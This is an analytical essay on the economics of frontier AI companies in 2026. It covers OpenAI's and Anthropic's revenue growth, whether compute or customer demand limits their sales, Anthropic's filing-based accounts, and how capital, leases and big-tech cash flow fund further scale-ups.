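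You and Bye point to two bursts of revenue growth as evidence that capability steps start new adoption curves. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annual revenue to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then settled at threefold a year. Epoch AI dates that change to the end of 2023, with growth of 13.8-fold a year before it and 3.2-fold after, using a method that accepts a break in the trend only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The second burst began late in 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when coding agents became good enough for programmers to hand them real work. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter.

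A rapid rise followed by a slower one fits a series of stacked S-curves. But two bursts are a small sample, and neither isolates the effect of better models. ChatGPT was both a better language model and a new way to reach one, and coding agents combined a stronger model with software that let it edit files and run programs. Some of each burst may have been pent-up demand for abilities that earlier models already had.

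You and Bye leave open how many thresholds remain. They suggest the next could be agents that carry out large projects, or agents that do white-collar work well beyond programming. Rapid growth in customer service spending in Ramp's data might be the start of another curve, though one adding only modest revenue, since cheaper models can handle much of that work.

### The slowdown at Anthropic, and then at OpenAI

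Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from an exceptional 144% in the second. This slowdown does not by itself show that the adoption curve is flattening. Growth of 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, and tripling it takes only 32% a quarter.

Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52%. Mowshowitz blames the products more than the prices. Customers disliked several of the Claude Opus models, the stronger Fable model came with data-retention terms that deterred some of them, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also argue that usage dips in the third quarter because of summer holidays. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and Anthropic's run rate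 then rose 14% in October.

OpenAI went through the same cycle at a different time. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) attributes the recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into agents. Then GPT-6.2 disappointed, existing customers did not raise their spending, and the run rate stayed flat for two months.

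| Booked revenue, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | – |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 76% |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% |

The first-quarter figures are calculated from the later figures, the reported growth and the nine-month totals. Anthropic's share of the combined total rose from 45% to 63% in the second quarter and stayed there in the third. The combined growth rate is steadier than either company's, which suggests that some of the swings in each company's growth came from customers moving between the two.

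Adding the companies' revenue together only partly removes the problem. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, OpenAI might record $80 of it, while Anthropic records all $100. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic would then raise combined revenue by $20 even though spending hasn't changed. A customer who leaves both for Google's Gemini or a free Chinese model lowers combined revenue even if total AI use is growing. A shortage of computing power can also hold down sales when demand is strong.

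OpenAI's two months of flat revenue are some evidence that growth depends more on better models than on diffusion. If growth came mostly from diffusion, one weak release would matter little, because firms would keep adopting and learning to use the models already on sale. OpenAI's revenue seems to have depended on its newest model being worth paying more for. But Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, so customers may have kept expanding their use of AI with a rival's product. Only a stall in the industry's total revenue after weak releases from every company would distinguish the two explanations.

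### How soon would a ceiling show?

Suppose that AI revenue is on a single S-curve after all, and that the only question is how high it goes. Take the $105 billion of August 2026 as the starting point and let revenue follow a logistic curve with a slope of ln 3, about 1.10, so that it would triple every year if the ceiling were infinitely far away. With ceiling *M* in billions of dollars, revenue after *t* years is

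*R*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + ((*M* − 105)/105) × 3^(−*t*)).

| Years after August 2026 | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $10 trillion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260 billion | $310 billion | $315 billion |
| 2 | $510 billion | $870 billion | $945 billion |
| 3 | $760 billion | $2.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

The two ceilings differ tenfold, but revenue after one year differs by only 16%, which is less than the gap between OpenAI's two run rates for the same month. If both curves are instead set to be growing at a tripling pace in August 2026 itself, which is what an observer would see, they reach $286 billion and $312 billion after a year, 8% apart.

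The figures since August don't help answer the question. Starting from the end of July, when Anthropic's part of the $105 billion was measured, the curves in the table reach $134 billion and $138 billion by the end of October. The actual total was about $131 billion, but one company's bad month could easily explain the shortfall. Anthropic warns in its filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, but a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to say so whatever it expects.

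An estimate of the ceiling from the value of the work can narrow the range a little. Epoch AI tried one in late 2025. About 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy consists of tasks that people could do remotely. If AI made that work 10% more productive and its suppliers kept 10% of the gain, they would earn

$110 trillion × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = $220 billion a year.

Epoch AI called the inputs speculative and meant the estimate to apply to the products of that time and the near future. By August 2026, the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate by the research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye. Either Epoch AI's estimate was too low, or better models had already raised the ceiling. The adoption figures suggest some of both, since few firms were using AI deeply enough for the market to be nearly saturated.

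The same formula shows what the larger ceilings would require. Remote-compatible work is worth about $22 trillion, so to earn $1 trillion, AI suppliers would have to collect 4.5% of its value, for example by raising productivity 45% and keeping a tenth of the gain. To earn $10 trillion, they would have to collect 45%, so AI would have to do a large part of the work itself or spread far beyond tasks that people can do from a desk. Today's models can't do that, so a $10 trillion ceiling depends on much better models, whereas $1 trillion might be possible with modest improvements and enough time for customers to adopt them.

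A company that ordered a large data centre in August 2026 had to choose its size while the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The data centre would open around August 2028, when the curves are about $360 billion a year apart.

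## Is AI revenue limited by customers or by computing capacity?

Both of those revenue curves assume that an AI company can serve everyone who wants to buy. When chips are scarce it can't, and its revenue depends on how many chips it has. Suppose a company has enough chips to sell $10 billion of AI a month at current prices, while customers want $15 billion's worth. It earns $10 billion, and it would still earn $10 billion if demand doubled, so anyone who fitted a diffusion curve to its revenue would conclude that adoption had stopped. If customers want only $8 billion's worth, the company earns $8 billion, and a new data centre adds nothing to its revenue.

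The reinvestment loop works differently depending on whether computing capacity or customer demand limits revenue. When capacity is the limit, new chips bring in revenue as soon as they are running, and slow adoption has little effect on the company's revenue. A company limited by demand has to wait for more customer use before additional chips pay off.

### Does OpenAI's revenue follow its compute?

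The best-known case for a capacity limit comes from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". The table shows her figures beside estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converts OpenAI's hardware into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

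| End of year | Power capacity | H100 equivalents | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $12,000 |

Friar believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. But a company that never turned a customer away would show the same match between compute and revenue if it ordered chips in proportion to expected sales, and Friar says OpenAI commits capital in stages as signs of demand appear.

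The match also holds only when computing capacity is measured in gigawatts of electricity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its revenue grew tenfold, and revenue per H100 fell by about 40%. Perhaps more of the compute went to research, or OpenAI charged less for each answer. A company with more customers than it could serve would more likely have raised prices and earned more from each chip.

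Friar concedes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and OpenAI's stated priority for 2026 was to close the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Nine days after the post, Friar described a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies get from it (Estrada 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). These statements suggest that OpenAI was worried about demand as well as computing capacity.

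### The shortage of early 2026

The evidence for a capacity limit is stronger for the months that followed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting AI chips in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out. According to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, Amazon said "capacity constraints" were limiting its growth, and OpenAI scrapped its video-generation model. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers also saw usage limits and the blocking of third-party tools as signs of a shortage.

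Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That capacity was growing quickly too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

Rationing is good evidence of a capacity limit, because a company with idle chips has little reason to refuse paying customers. Limits on subscribers are weaker evidence, because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however much they use, and a peak-hour limit can therefore also protect the company's profit.

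Chip rents were also up about 30% for the year by May, according to Epoch AI. Google agreed to pay SpaceX a reported $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. That comes to about $11 per chip per hour, roughly double the price of short-term rentals at the time. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025.

SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explained in August why such prices could make sense. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he put the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that served customers, so it could pay SpaceX $25 million to $40 million and still make money. A company is unlikely to pay two or three times the normal rent while its own chips sit idle, though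 it might do so to get chips for training models.

### Tenfold revenue on three times the compute

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel raises the puzzle of why Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year when the leading companies' compute only triples. If revenue grew in proportion to compute, it would triple too.

Let *C* be a company's compute, *s* the share of it that serves customers, *P* the price of a unit of compute, and *m* the gross margin. Serving customers costs *C* × *s* × *P*, and that cost is the fraction 1 − *m* of revenue, so

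*R* = *C* × *s* × *P* / (1 − *m*).

If *R* grows tenfold and *C* threefold, the other terms have to supply a factor of about 3.3. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that all of them have been rising. He estimates that Anthropic's margin went from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% on its Fable model. That cuts the cost of serving from 60% of revenue to 20%, which is a factor of three by itself. Rents for short-term use had risen more than 40% from their February low. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers in 2024, and Dwarkesh Patel is confident that the share has since reached about half. (These figures are for different companies and years, so multiplying them together would overstate the effect.)

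Doing this again would be harder. A company with an 80% margin would have to raise it to 94% if it relied on margin alone. If it relied on price alone, its compute would have to become 3.3 times as expensive, and customers would have to pay the increase. If 40% of compute already serves customers, as Dylan Patel estimates, moving all the remaining chips from research and training to serving customers would multiply revenue by only 2.5 and leave the company with no successor model to sell.

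Dwarkesh Patel therefore expects compute to become much more expensive if revenue keeps growing at this rate. He reasons that an H100 running a model as good as a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the rental price when he wrote. He admits that predictions of scarcity have a poor record. One reader replied that Chinese models offer increasingly similar services at a fraction of the cost.

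Higher revenue per chip can also relax a capacity limit. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel calculated that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts to add $60 billion of revenue, which implied $15 million per megawatt. At the $50 million per megawatt he gave in August, 1.2 gigawatts would be enough.

Dylan Patel expects companies to devote a smaller share of their compute to customers over time, even though each megawatt earns more, because they value better models above the revenue they give up. He thinks this has already begun. Anthropic adds compute every month, but by August it was no longer adding $25 billion a month to its run rate, so he infers that most of the new chips were going to research. This is weak evidence that Anthropic chose research over customers, since chips that customers don't use also go to research. If he is right, the apparent shortage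 of capacity is partly the company's choice about how much to sell.

### How long can the leading companies outgrow the world's supply?

A shortage of chips doesn't limit every company equally. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of them. Including xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media, or ran models from smaller developers.

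This leaves OpenAI and Anthropic room to keep taking a larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's simple illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, which gives them about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Dylan Patel expects faster growth, with their share of new compute rising from about 30% in 2026 to half by the end of 2027. He thinks they could control most of the world's usable computing power in late 2028. They would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million per megawatt for that, and Google or Meta might refuse to sell.

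Epoch AI calculates that once that room has run out, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year to keep up fourfold annual growth, even with better chips. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy.

Growth in AI chip production may slow at about the same time. Dwarkesh Patel breaks the yearly tripling of compute into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from AI taking production away from phones and other devices. AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production lines is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take. Without that shift, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a company whose revenue was still tripling would need to nearly double its revenue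 per unit of compute every year.

### Has demand become the limit?

Several signs should differ depending on which limit applies.

| Sign | If chips are the limit | If customers are the limit | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of AI to customers | Steady or rising | Falls faster than costs | Falling fast |
| Revenue when capacity grows | Rises | Stays flat | Flat at OpenAI, rising at Anthropic |
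| Chip rents | Rise | Fall | High, but past their peak |
| Older chips | Companies keep them | Companies give them up | Anthropic is giving some up |

Prices are the clearest evidence that customers limit AI revenue. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts had already slowed its growth in the third quarter. A company with more customers than it can serve has no obvious reason to offer discounts, unless it wants to win market share for later.

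Falling costs could justify some of the price cuts. Li's figures imply that a given amount of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier, so prices could fall roughly 43% over a year without changing earnings per chip. But Anthropic's token prices fell 49% in the three months from late August, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on chip rentals. OpenAI says its new Jalapeño chip will make serving customers cheaper, but *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) presented the chip's first measured results only in August, so the chip probably explains little of the autumn cuts.

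Lower prices can still increase revenue if customers buy enough more, an effect called the Jevons paradox, which Friar expects to help OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% in a month. Usage had to rise 64% to keep spending level, so the 79% rise left spending only 8% higher. EconoTimes does not name the source of its data, but the slowdown agrees with other evidence. Kharazian of Ramp told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest and now use cheap models for much of their work. If a shortage of computing capacity were holding them back, they would be running into usage limits.

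OpenAI's flat revenue run rate from September to November is the most direct evidence that its revenue was limited by customers rather than computing capacity. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI's capacity to grow from about two gigawatts to more than five during 2026, so it was very likely adding chips in those months. It could have given all the new capacity to research, but it cut prices at the same time, which makes little sense for a company that is short of chips for customers.

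Chip rents are harder to interpret because they reflect demand from everyone, including OpenAI's competitors. Rents for one common Nvidia chip, the B200, rose 48% from late August even as Anthropic's token prices halved. Customers who switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run, still need chips to run it. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that open models' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 27% to 75%. OpenRouter's users are more likely than most to shop around, and Galaxy is an investor with a view on the market, but the shift shows how chips can be scarce while OpenAI is short of customers.

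Chip rents began to fall in November. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, and that an index of actual rental deals was 9% to 24% below its recent peaks, depending on the chip. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. That decision is weak evidence of idle capacity, because those chips amount to less than 5% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and newer chips do the same work with less power.

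The evidence suggests that a shortage of chips limited sales in the first half of 2026, at least at Anthropic, and that by autumn demand was the main limit at OpenAI and perhaps at Anthropic too. Spring revenue therefore understated demand, while the slowdown since August probably reflects how much customers are willing to pay.

Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and new American rules that stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Southeast Asia may free up more. The last shortage ended abruptly when the chips that owners had ordered during it arrived. An H100 rented for $4.70 an hour in 2023, and sometimes for more than $8, but the price then fell to about $2, which gave Latent Space's *$2 H100s* its title.

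## Does revenue cover the cost of the next scale-up?

Cheaper chips lower the cost of the next generation of models, but an AI company still has to fund it. In Dario Amodei's hypothetical example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $3 billion after the cost of serving customers, yet the company loses $7 billion that year because it is already spending $10 billion on the successor.

If the pattern repeats, losses grow as fast as training costs. The $10 billion successor earns $40 billion and costs $10 billion to serve, while the company spends $100 billion on the next model and loses $70 billion. Each model's revenue, after serving costs, covers its own training three times over, so the company loses money only because the next model costs ten times as much to train. If training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they do, the company would lose only $0.5 billion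 in the first year.

### Accounts for a company in a steady state

Amodei's other hypothetical company is no longer scaling up so steeply. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers, who pay it $150 billion. That leaves a profit of $50 billion before salaries and other costs.

Let *s* be the share of compute that serves customers and *m* the gross margin. The revenue from each dollar spent on compute is then

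*s* / (1 − *m*).

In the example, the share of compute used for research (*s*) is a half and the gross margin (*m*) is two thirds, so revenue is $1.50 per dollar of compute. Revenue exceeds the cost of compute whenever *s* is smaller than *m*. Amodei expected the industry to reach that point in a year or two, as long as companies predicted demand correctly.

He had two reasons to think the position would last. First, companies can't move far from an even split, because one that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers, and one that served nobody couldn't raise money or buy next year's compute. Second, only three or four companies can afford to compete, as in cloud computing, and with so few sellers, price competition doesn't push margins down to zero.

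Dwarkesh Patel objected that a company has a margin only because its model is among the best, so if it stopped training, it would be profitable for a couple of months and then lose that margin. On this view, training is a permanent running cost, and calculating profit one model at a time is misleading. Amodei replied that the cost of training would eventually level off, because compute now triples every year and he doesn't expect even an economy transformed by AI to grow more than 10% to 20% a year. That answers the objection for the long run, but until costs level off, a company has to pay for the next model as well as the current one.

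### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock-market listing, reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and the computing and infrastructure costs of research at $9.7 billion. Kahn also relays the company's claim that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing.

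These figures don't agree. The two costs add up to $12.1 billion, which gives only about $1.35 of revenue per dollar.

Most of the difference comes from Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for the company's whole compute bill for the half-year. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire research budget, including researchers' pay. With the $8.945 billion total, each dollar of compute brought in $1.82.

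The rest of the difference comes from the period covered. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that the two-dollar claim describes only the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute cost $5.6 billion. That quarter had Anthropic's highest ratio of revenue to compute cost so far.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
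| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.1 billion | about $3 billion | just under $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

The ratio in the first row comes from Parekh, the ratio in the second from Tully, and the compute bill in the last from You. The compute figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

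Anthropic's business differs from Amodei's steady state in two ways that partly cancel out. Amodei assumed that serving customers would take half of the compute bill, but it took about 27% of Anthropic's. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates less than a third. Anthropic's gross margin was also higher, at 85% where Amodei assumed 67%, because customers paid nearly seven dollars for each dollar it cost to serve them. Anthropic therefore gave almost three quarters of its compute to research and still took in more than its whole compute bill.

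Anthropic's quarterly figures also allow a rough, real version of Amodei's accounts for a single model. They imply that the company spent about $7.5 billion on compute in 2025. Counting all of that as the cost of the models that customers bought in 2026 overstates their cost, because some of the compute served customers in 2025. Even so, in the first half of 2026 customers paid $13.9 billion more than it cost to serve them, nearly twice Anthropic's entire 2025 compute bill. Over the same six months Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for new research. It did better than the invented company in Amodei's example because its models earned more and its compute bill grew about fourfold in a year rather than tenfold.

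The whole research bill is a fairer cost for a generation of models than the price of the final training run. Epoch AI compared the two at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took only a minority of research compute. The rest goes on work such as experiments, and a company that left it out would think its models much more profitable than they are. (Anthropic also trained some of its 2026 models in 2026, so the line between one generation and the next is blurred.)

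Anthropic has other costs besides compute. Its total operating expenses in the first half were $17.0 billion, so it would have needed $1.90 of revenue per compute dollar to break even, and it reported an operating loss of $693 million. Its bank balance still rose. Tully reports that the business brought in $3.93 billion of cash and spent $482 million on equipment. A company can report a loss and still gain cash when some of its expenses, such as employees' shares, aren't paid in cash.

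The net loss of $80.7 billion that Anthropic reported for the half-year has little to do with whether it can pay for larger models. Parekh explains that about $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company.

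The third quarter was worse for reinvestment. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter, but the compute bill grew by about $4.3 billion, or roughly 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. About half of the bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute rented at short notice, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Expenses also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

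If long contracts had cut the price of the short-notice compute by a third, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion instead of a $567 million loss. According to Nolan, it expects to replace the expensive capacity as its own dedicated data centres open. Excluding the donation charge and employees' shares, the company's operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. The third-quarter loss is therefore weak evidence that the business can't cover its costs, but it does show that a company pays more for compute when it grows faster than planned.

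Falling prices are a bigger threat to the gross margin. If Anthropic had charged half as much in the first half of 2026 and sold the same amount, its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, less than its compute bill. If the lower price had doubled usage, revenue would have stayed the same, but serving customers would have cost another $2.4 billion, and revenue would have been $1.44 per dollar of compute. The actual effect depends on how quickly the cost of serving falls. Anthropic's token prices did halve in the three months from late August.

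### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus for its own listing, so its figures are less complete. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

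If those payments were about $17 billion, OpenAI earned roughly 77 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft. This only approximates its revenue per dollar of compute, because OpenAI also bought compute elsewhere, which would lower the figure, and some of the payments may have been for other things, which would raise it. Anthropic's figure for all of 2025 was about 60 cents. Neither company could have paid for its compute from sales that year, so both were in the position of Amodei's loss-making company.

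Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue per compute dollar diverged in 2026. Anthropic's rose well above $1. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year, according to You. If its 2025 payments to Microsoft grew at that rate, they would be about $50 billion in 2026, while its revenue is heading for about $35 billion. Its revenue per compute dollar would then be slightly lower than in 2025. This is an extrapolation, but it fits Dina's report that OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter even as its revenue reached $10 billion.

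### How fast can revenue alone pay for growth?

Suppose a company spends a constant share *k* of its revenue *R* on compute. Its compute spending is *k* × *R*, and if *k* doesn't change, spending grows exactly as fast as revenue. The amount of computing power it gets grows faster than that, because chips improve. Let *r* be the factor by which revenue grows in a year and *v* the yearly gain in computing power per dollar. Physical compute then grows by *r* × *v* a year, and the time it takes to grow tenfold is

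*T* = ln 10 / ln(*r* × *v*) years.

The calculations here assume *v* = 1.4, a little below Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.5. If revenue triples every year, compute grows 4.2-fold a year and a tenfold scale-up takes about 1.6 years. If revenue grows 50% a year, compute grows 2.1-fold a year and the scale-up takes about 3.1 years.

| Yearly revenue growth | Yearly compute growth (*v* = 1.4) | Years per tenfold scale-up | Years if compute gets no cheaper (*v* = 1) |
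|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.4 | 12.6 |

The last column matters because AI companies rent most of their chips, and better chips don't help a renter if the rent rises with them. Rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. During a shortage, chip owners keep much of the gain from better hardware, and AI companies have to rely on revenue growth alone. Slow revenue growth then delays the next scale-up far more. If revenue grows 1.2-fold a year, the wait for a tenfold scale-up rises from four years to more than twelve.

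The rule also gives the revenue growth needed for a given scale-up. The compute used in leading training runs has been growing fivefold a year. To keep up that pace while spending the same share of its revenue on training, a company would have to increase revenue about 3.6-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than that in 2025 and the first half of 2026, but from August to October it grew at a pace of only 2.5-fold to threefold a year.

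Chip production is a separate limit. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose compute grew only at that rate would need about two and a half years for a tenfold scale-up, however much money it had. Revenue growth of 1.8-fold a year would be enough to pay for that growth in compute. If the leading companies' revenue kept tripling after they had no more chips to take over from other users, the extra money would mostly raise chip prices.

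### Changing the share of revenue spent on compute

A company can avoid the rule for a while by spending a larger share of its revenue on compute. Anthropic spent 251% of its revenue on compute in the first quarter of 2025, with investors covering the excess. The share fell to 48% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose to about 58% in the third.

Anthropic's third-quarter margin of 15% suggests how much further the share of its revenue spent on compute could rise. If it had put the whole margin into compute, that share would have been about 73%, and its compute spending would have been about 1.26 times as high. This would be a one-time increase, equal to about two and a half months of growth for a company whose revenue triples every year.

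Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If that continues while revenue triples each year, the share of revenue spent on compute will rise by a third annually and pass 73% in about ten months. The company would then need outside money despite its rapid revenue growth.

The size of the gap depends heavily on revenue growth. The next table starts from Anthropic's third-quarter figures, annualized to about $68 billion of revenue and $40 billion of compute spending. It assumes that compute spending quadruples every year and other cash costs stay at 27% of revenue.

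| Yearly revenue growth | Cash left in the first year | Cash left in the second year | Two years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | +$21 billion | +$83 billion | +$104 billion |
| 3-fold | +$4 billion | −$75 billion | −$71 billion |
| 2-fold | −$15 billion | −$203 billion | −$218 billion |

The example is plausible. Its compute bill for the first year is about $87 billion, and Anthropic's contracts already oblige it to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It isn't a forecast, though, because Anthropic could slow its spending if sales disappointed.

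### Who pays when revenue falls short?

Anthropic can cover a gap of that size for now by selling shares. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its stock-market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total, about $213 billion, would cover the two-year gap in the middle row three times over but fall just short of the gap in the bottom row.

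Even in the better case, where revenue keeps tripling and compute spending keeps quadrupling, the gap in the third year alone would be about $570 billion, as much as seven record-size stock listings would raise. So new capital can delay when compute spending has to slow to the pace of revenue growth, but probably by only two or three years.

SpaceX, whose SpaceXAI division develops models, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a minor site whose figure is less well sourced than the others. Including the $65 billion that Anthropic raised from private investors in May, the three companies raised about $343 billion in nine months, though SpaceX must also fund its rocket business.

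OpenAI needs the money sooner. If its revenue and costs both tripled in 2026, its operating loss would triple to about $63 billion, half of what it raised in March. It would need less cash than that, because part of the loss is probably stock compensation and other non-cash costs.

Borrowing is the second source of funds. Anthropic has borrowed through convertible notes, and it also had a credit line that brought its available funds to $146.6 billion at the end of September, according to Nolan. Leases work much like loans. Parekh reports that Anthropic has agreed to lease about $161 billion of Google's AI chips for five years through the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic can use the chips from the start and pay for them over the five years, ideally from the revenue they bring in.

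The third source, the cash flow of large technology companies, is easy to overlook because much of it never appears in an AI company's accounts. Suppose a company triples its purchases of chips every year and uses each chip for five years. In the year it buys $100 billion of chips, it records a fifth of that cost as an expense, along with a fifth of the $33 billion, $11 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion it spent over the previous four years. The total expense is about $30 billion, but the company needs $100 billion in cash.

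An AI company that rents pays roughly the $30 billion, plus the owner's profit. The owner has to find the other $70 billion. Because it rented its compute, Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the half-year when its compute bill was $8.9 billion. It now plans to buy some of its chips. According to Tully, equipment makes up roughly 80% of a data centre's cost, and most of that goes on chips. Compute should then cost Anthropic less over the life of a chip, but it will have to pay much more of the cost in advance.

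Industry-wide investment in AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. Comparing the two exaggerates the shortfall, because most AI chips do other companies' work, much of which pays for itself in other ways. Even so, generative AI sales can't be paying for most of this investment. Data centre owners are funding it with profits from older businesses and borrowed money.

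Some developers don't need AI revenue to pay for their next model. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI get their compute from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Advertising pays for most of what Google and Meta do, so their models can keep getting larger even if customers adopt them slowly, as long as shareholders accept the spending. Slow adoption would do more damage to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to fund them, and it could leave the largest models to companies that have one.

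### Is the money going round in circles?

Some of the capital comes from the companies that sell the compute, and critics often object that such deals are circular. A supplier buys shares in an AI company, the AI company spends the money on the supplier's cloud, and both report growth although no outside customer has paid anything. The investment firm InterCapital describes one such deal from April 2026, in which Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

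Suppose Anthropic spends the full $25 billion with Amazon straight away. Amazon has its cash back, its cloud division reports $25 billion of sales, and Anthropic reports $25 billion of new funding. Adding the two figures to estimate how much money is flowing into AI would count the same money twice.

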